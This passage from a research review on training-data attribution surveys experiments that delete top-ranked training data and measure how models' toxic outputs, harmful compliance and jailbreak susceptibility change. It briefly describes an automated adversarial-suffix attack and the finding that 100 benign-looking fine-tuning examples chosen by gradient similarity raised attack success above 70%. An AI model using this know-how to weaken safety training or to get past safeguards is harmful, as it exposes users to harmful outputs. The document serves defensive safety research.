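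The comparison is somewhat harder for the older methods, because they estimate how an average retrained model would behave, while this test measures effects on one particular training run. MAGIC's score also falls as more of the data is deleted, up to 20% in these tests, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

Comparing MAGIC's predictions with absolute changes in loss can also reveal a constant error in the scores, an error that the datamodeling score misses. If every score were 0.001 too high, as in the previous section's example, the predicted loss would be off by 0.5 whenever 500 images were deleted. Ilyas and Engstrom plot predicted and actual losses for one random test example in each setting and find that the two match closely in absolute terms. They do not report top-k shares, but MAGIC's scores would be a good basis for computing them.

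Accurate predictions for random deletions don't guarantee accurate predictions for deleting the top-ranked group. In the earlier example of forty documents that state the same fact, each document's derivative is small, and so is their sum. A random 1% deletion has about a 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of removing all forty, so the test would practically never include the case where the prediction fails.

Computing MAGIC's scores for one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each further query takes the same amount again. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the derivatives for many queries at once. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of data from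 those early steps.

### Removing documents that state a fact

Removal tests on language models are easiest when researchers know what the model should forget. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, corrupts facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. The researchers delete the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrain the model, and run it five times on the test questions to measure how often, on average, it still repeats the false fact. Deleting examples chosen by attribution methods lowered this rate more than deleting those chosen by simpler baselines.

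This shows that the rankings find the planted examples. We can learn little from it about natural facts, because the researchers chose how many documents would contain each false fact.

*Rewriting History* (2025) avoids retraining from the beginning by starting at intermediate points in training, replacing documents relevant to a test question, and continuing training. Average accuracy fell in every test. Replacing documents chosen by BM25, which ranks them by the words they share with the question, lowered it more than replacing the same number chosen by DPR, a neural retriever that compares text embeddings. So for these factual questions, documents that share words with the question affect the answer. The test does not measure how much the remaining documents contribute.

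Berdoz and colleagues checked that their tail-patch results agree with full retraining. For each query, they removed the top k samples, retrained the model and compared the query's loss before and after. They compared four ranking methods this way, including BM25 and TrackStar.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference data

Xiao and Aranguri's deletion of 30,000 preference pairs, described in the first section, was part of a larger test on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. When trained on all the pairs, the model answered 7.6% of harmful requests that had a formatting instruction attached, up from almost none before preference training. They deleted 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs, chosen at random or by one of three rankings, and retrained the model. One ranking used internal activations, another used the gradient method LESS, and the third used a language model to judge how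 toxic the responses were.

| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Activations | Toxicity judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 (0.8%) | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 (3.2%) | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 (7.9%) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The model hardly ever complied before preference training, so the total effect of the preference data was about 7.6 percentage points. Deleting the judge's top 3,000 pairs, fewer than 1% of the total, removed 4.1 of those points, or 54%. This is strong evidence that influence is concentrated, though 3,000 pairs is still many more than a handful.

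Removing the first 3,000 pairs in the activation ranking lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 0.83 points per thousand pairs. Removing the next 9,000 lowered it by 0.20 points per thousand, and the next 18,000 by 0.02. The remaining 2.9% of harmful answers came from pairs outside the top 30,000 or from the way the remaining pairs act together.

The differences between neighboring cells are less certain. The confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and the three random deletions gave rates 1.5 points apart. Noise of that size could explain why the judge's results hardly change with the number of pairs. It is less likely to explain the whole rise under LESS, from 3.1% with 12,000 pairs deleted to 5.8% with 30,000, so some of the pairs LESS ranked between those cutoffs probably taught the model to refuse.

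Removing pairs according to which model wrote the responses worked even better. Twenty language models had written them, and Xiao and Aranguri deleted every pair from the four models most overrepresented at the top of a ranking. The rate fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking used to pick the four. If all twenty models had contributed equally, this deletion would have removed about 76,000 pairs, so the lowest rate may reflect the removal of many weakly harmful pairs that no top-30,000 list included.

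### Removing data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model easier to manipulate into harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set with 939,343 examples. They used a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to rank the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe responses. Then they deleted the top 20%, about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned four other models with three seeds each. They tested the models with an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

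| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Top-ranked 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Deleting the top-ranked examples improved safety more than deleting random ones for every model, so the ranking does find examples that weaken safety. For the 8-billion-parameter model, random deletion accounts for 2 of the 4.7 points of improvement, although differences this small are uncertain with three seeds.

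Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.2 with other cutoffs. The attack succeeded 35.0% of the time after deleting the top 5%, 33.7% after 10%, 30.3% after 20% and 39.0% after 40%. Deleting the top 5% lowered the success rate by 3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the top 20%, so the benefit came gradually, from tens of thousands of examples. The reversal at 40% suggests that many examples ranked between 20% and 40% help the model resist the attack. The standard errors are as large as 1.5 points, so the differences between the first few cutoffs are only approximate.

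A small set of examples can have a large effect when a model trains on it alone. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who selected 100 harmless-looking examples with gradients close to those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on those 100 raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Deleting the selected examples from a large dataset might not prevent the damage, though, since other examples may have the same effect.

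When Reddy and colleagues used a version of that selection method to delete 20% of Tulu 3, the attack success rate hardly changed for Qwen (46.3%) or Olmo (49.0%) but fell to 35.3% for the smaller Llama model. The top-ranked examples can be enough to cause a behavior even if removing them doesn't prevent it.

### Removing toxic documents from pretraining data

Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to pretraining a language model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Coalson's team traced toxic outputs of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, to its training text of 1 billion tokens. Deleting the top 10% of documents by influence lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting the top half lowered it by 33%, but also made perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text 21% worse.

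If removing a small set of documents reduces toxicity, that set matters. If it doesn't, either toxicity depends on many documents or the ranking missed the ones that matter, and the test can't show which. Matlin and colleagues favor the second explanation, at least in part. They write that the document scores mixed up common function words, isolated outlier tokens in harmless text and passages that were actually toxic.

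Coalson and colleagues then worked with tokens instead of documents, identifying about 2% of tokens as toxic and penalizing the model for learning them during pretraining. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Influence may therefore be concentrated in a few tokens even when removing whole documents has only a weak effect. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the penalty trains the model away from the tokens, as mislabeling does for images, while deletion only withholds data.

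Matlin and colleagues distinguish between deleting a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture, and point out that estimating the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of another. They also note that the sum of individual document scores does not equal the effect of the group.

### The missing test at pretraining scale

None of these studies deletes top-ranked documents from the full pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters and then retrains it. The tests on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters change only fine-tuning or preference data. *LoRIF* computes attribution scores for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, but it scores fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining text, and its researchers lacked the resources to retrain either model. They instead used a variant of the tail-patch test, which measures the influence of only the top-ranked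 examples, not the rest. On GPT-2 small, which they could retrain, methods with a higher datamodeling score usually had a higher tail-patch score too. That supports using the tail-patch test to compare methods, but not to estimate the top-ranked examples' share of influence.

A fair test with five versions of the training data and five seeds each would take 25 pretraining runs, which would cost at least tens of millions of dollars based on the cost Grosse and colleagues give for one run. Researchers can use one set of runs for many queries only if they delete the top documents for all of them together, which makes it harder to tell which deletion affected which query. Access to data and checkpoints is also an obstacle, even for the shorter runs that follow pretraining. Xiao and Aranguri write that OLMo is the only recent, competitive family of open models whose developers release the post-training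 data and intermediate checkpoints needed for such a test.
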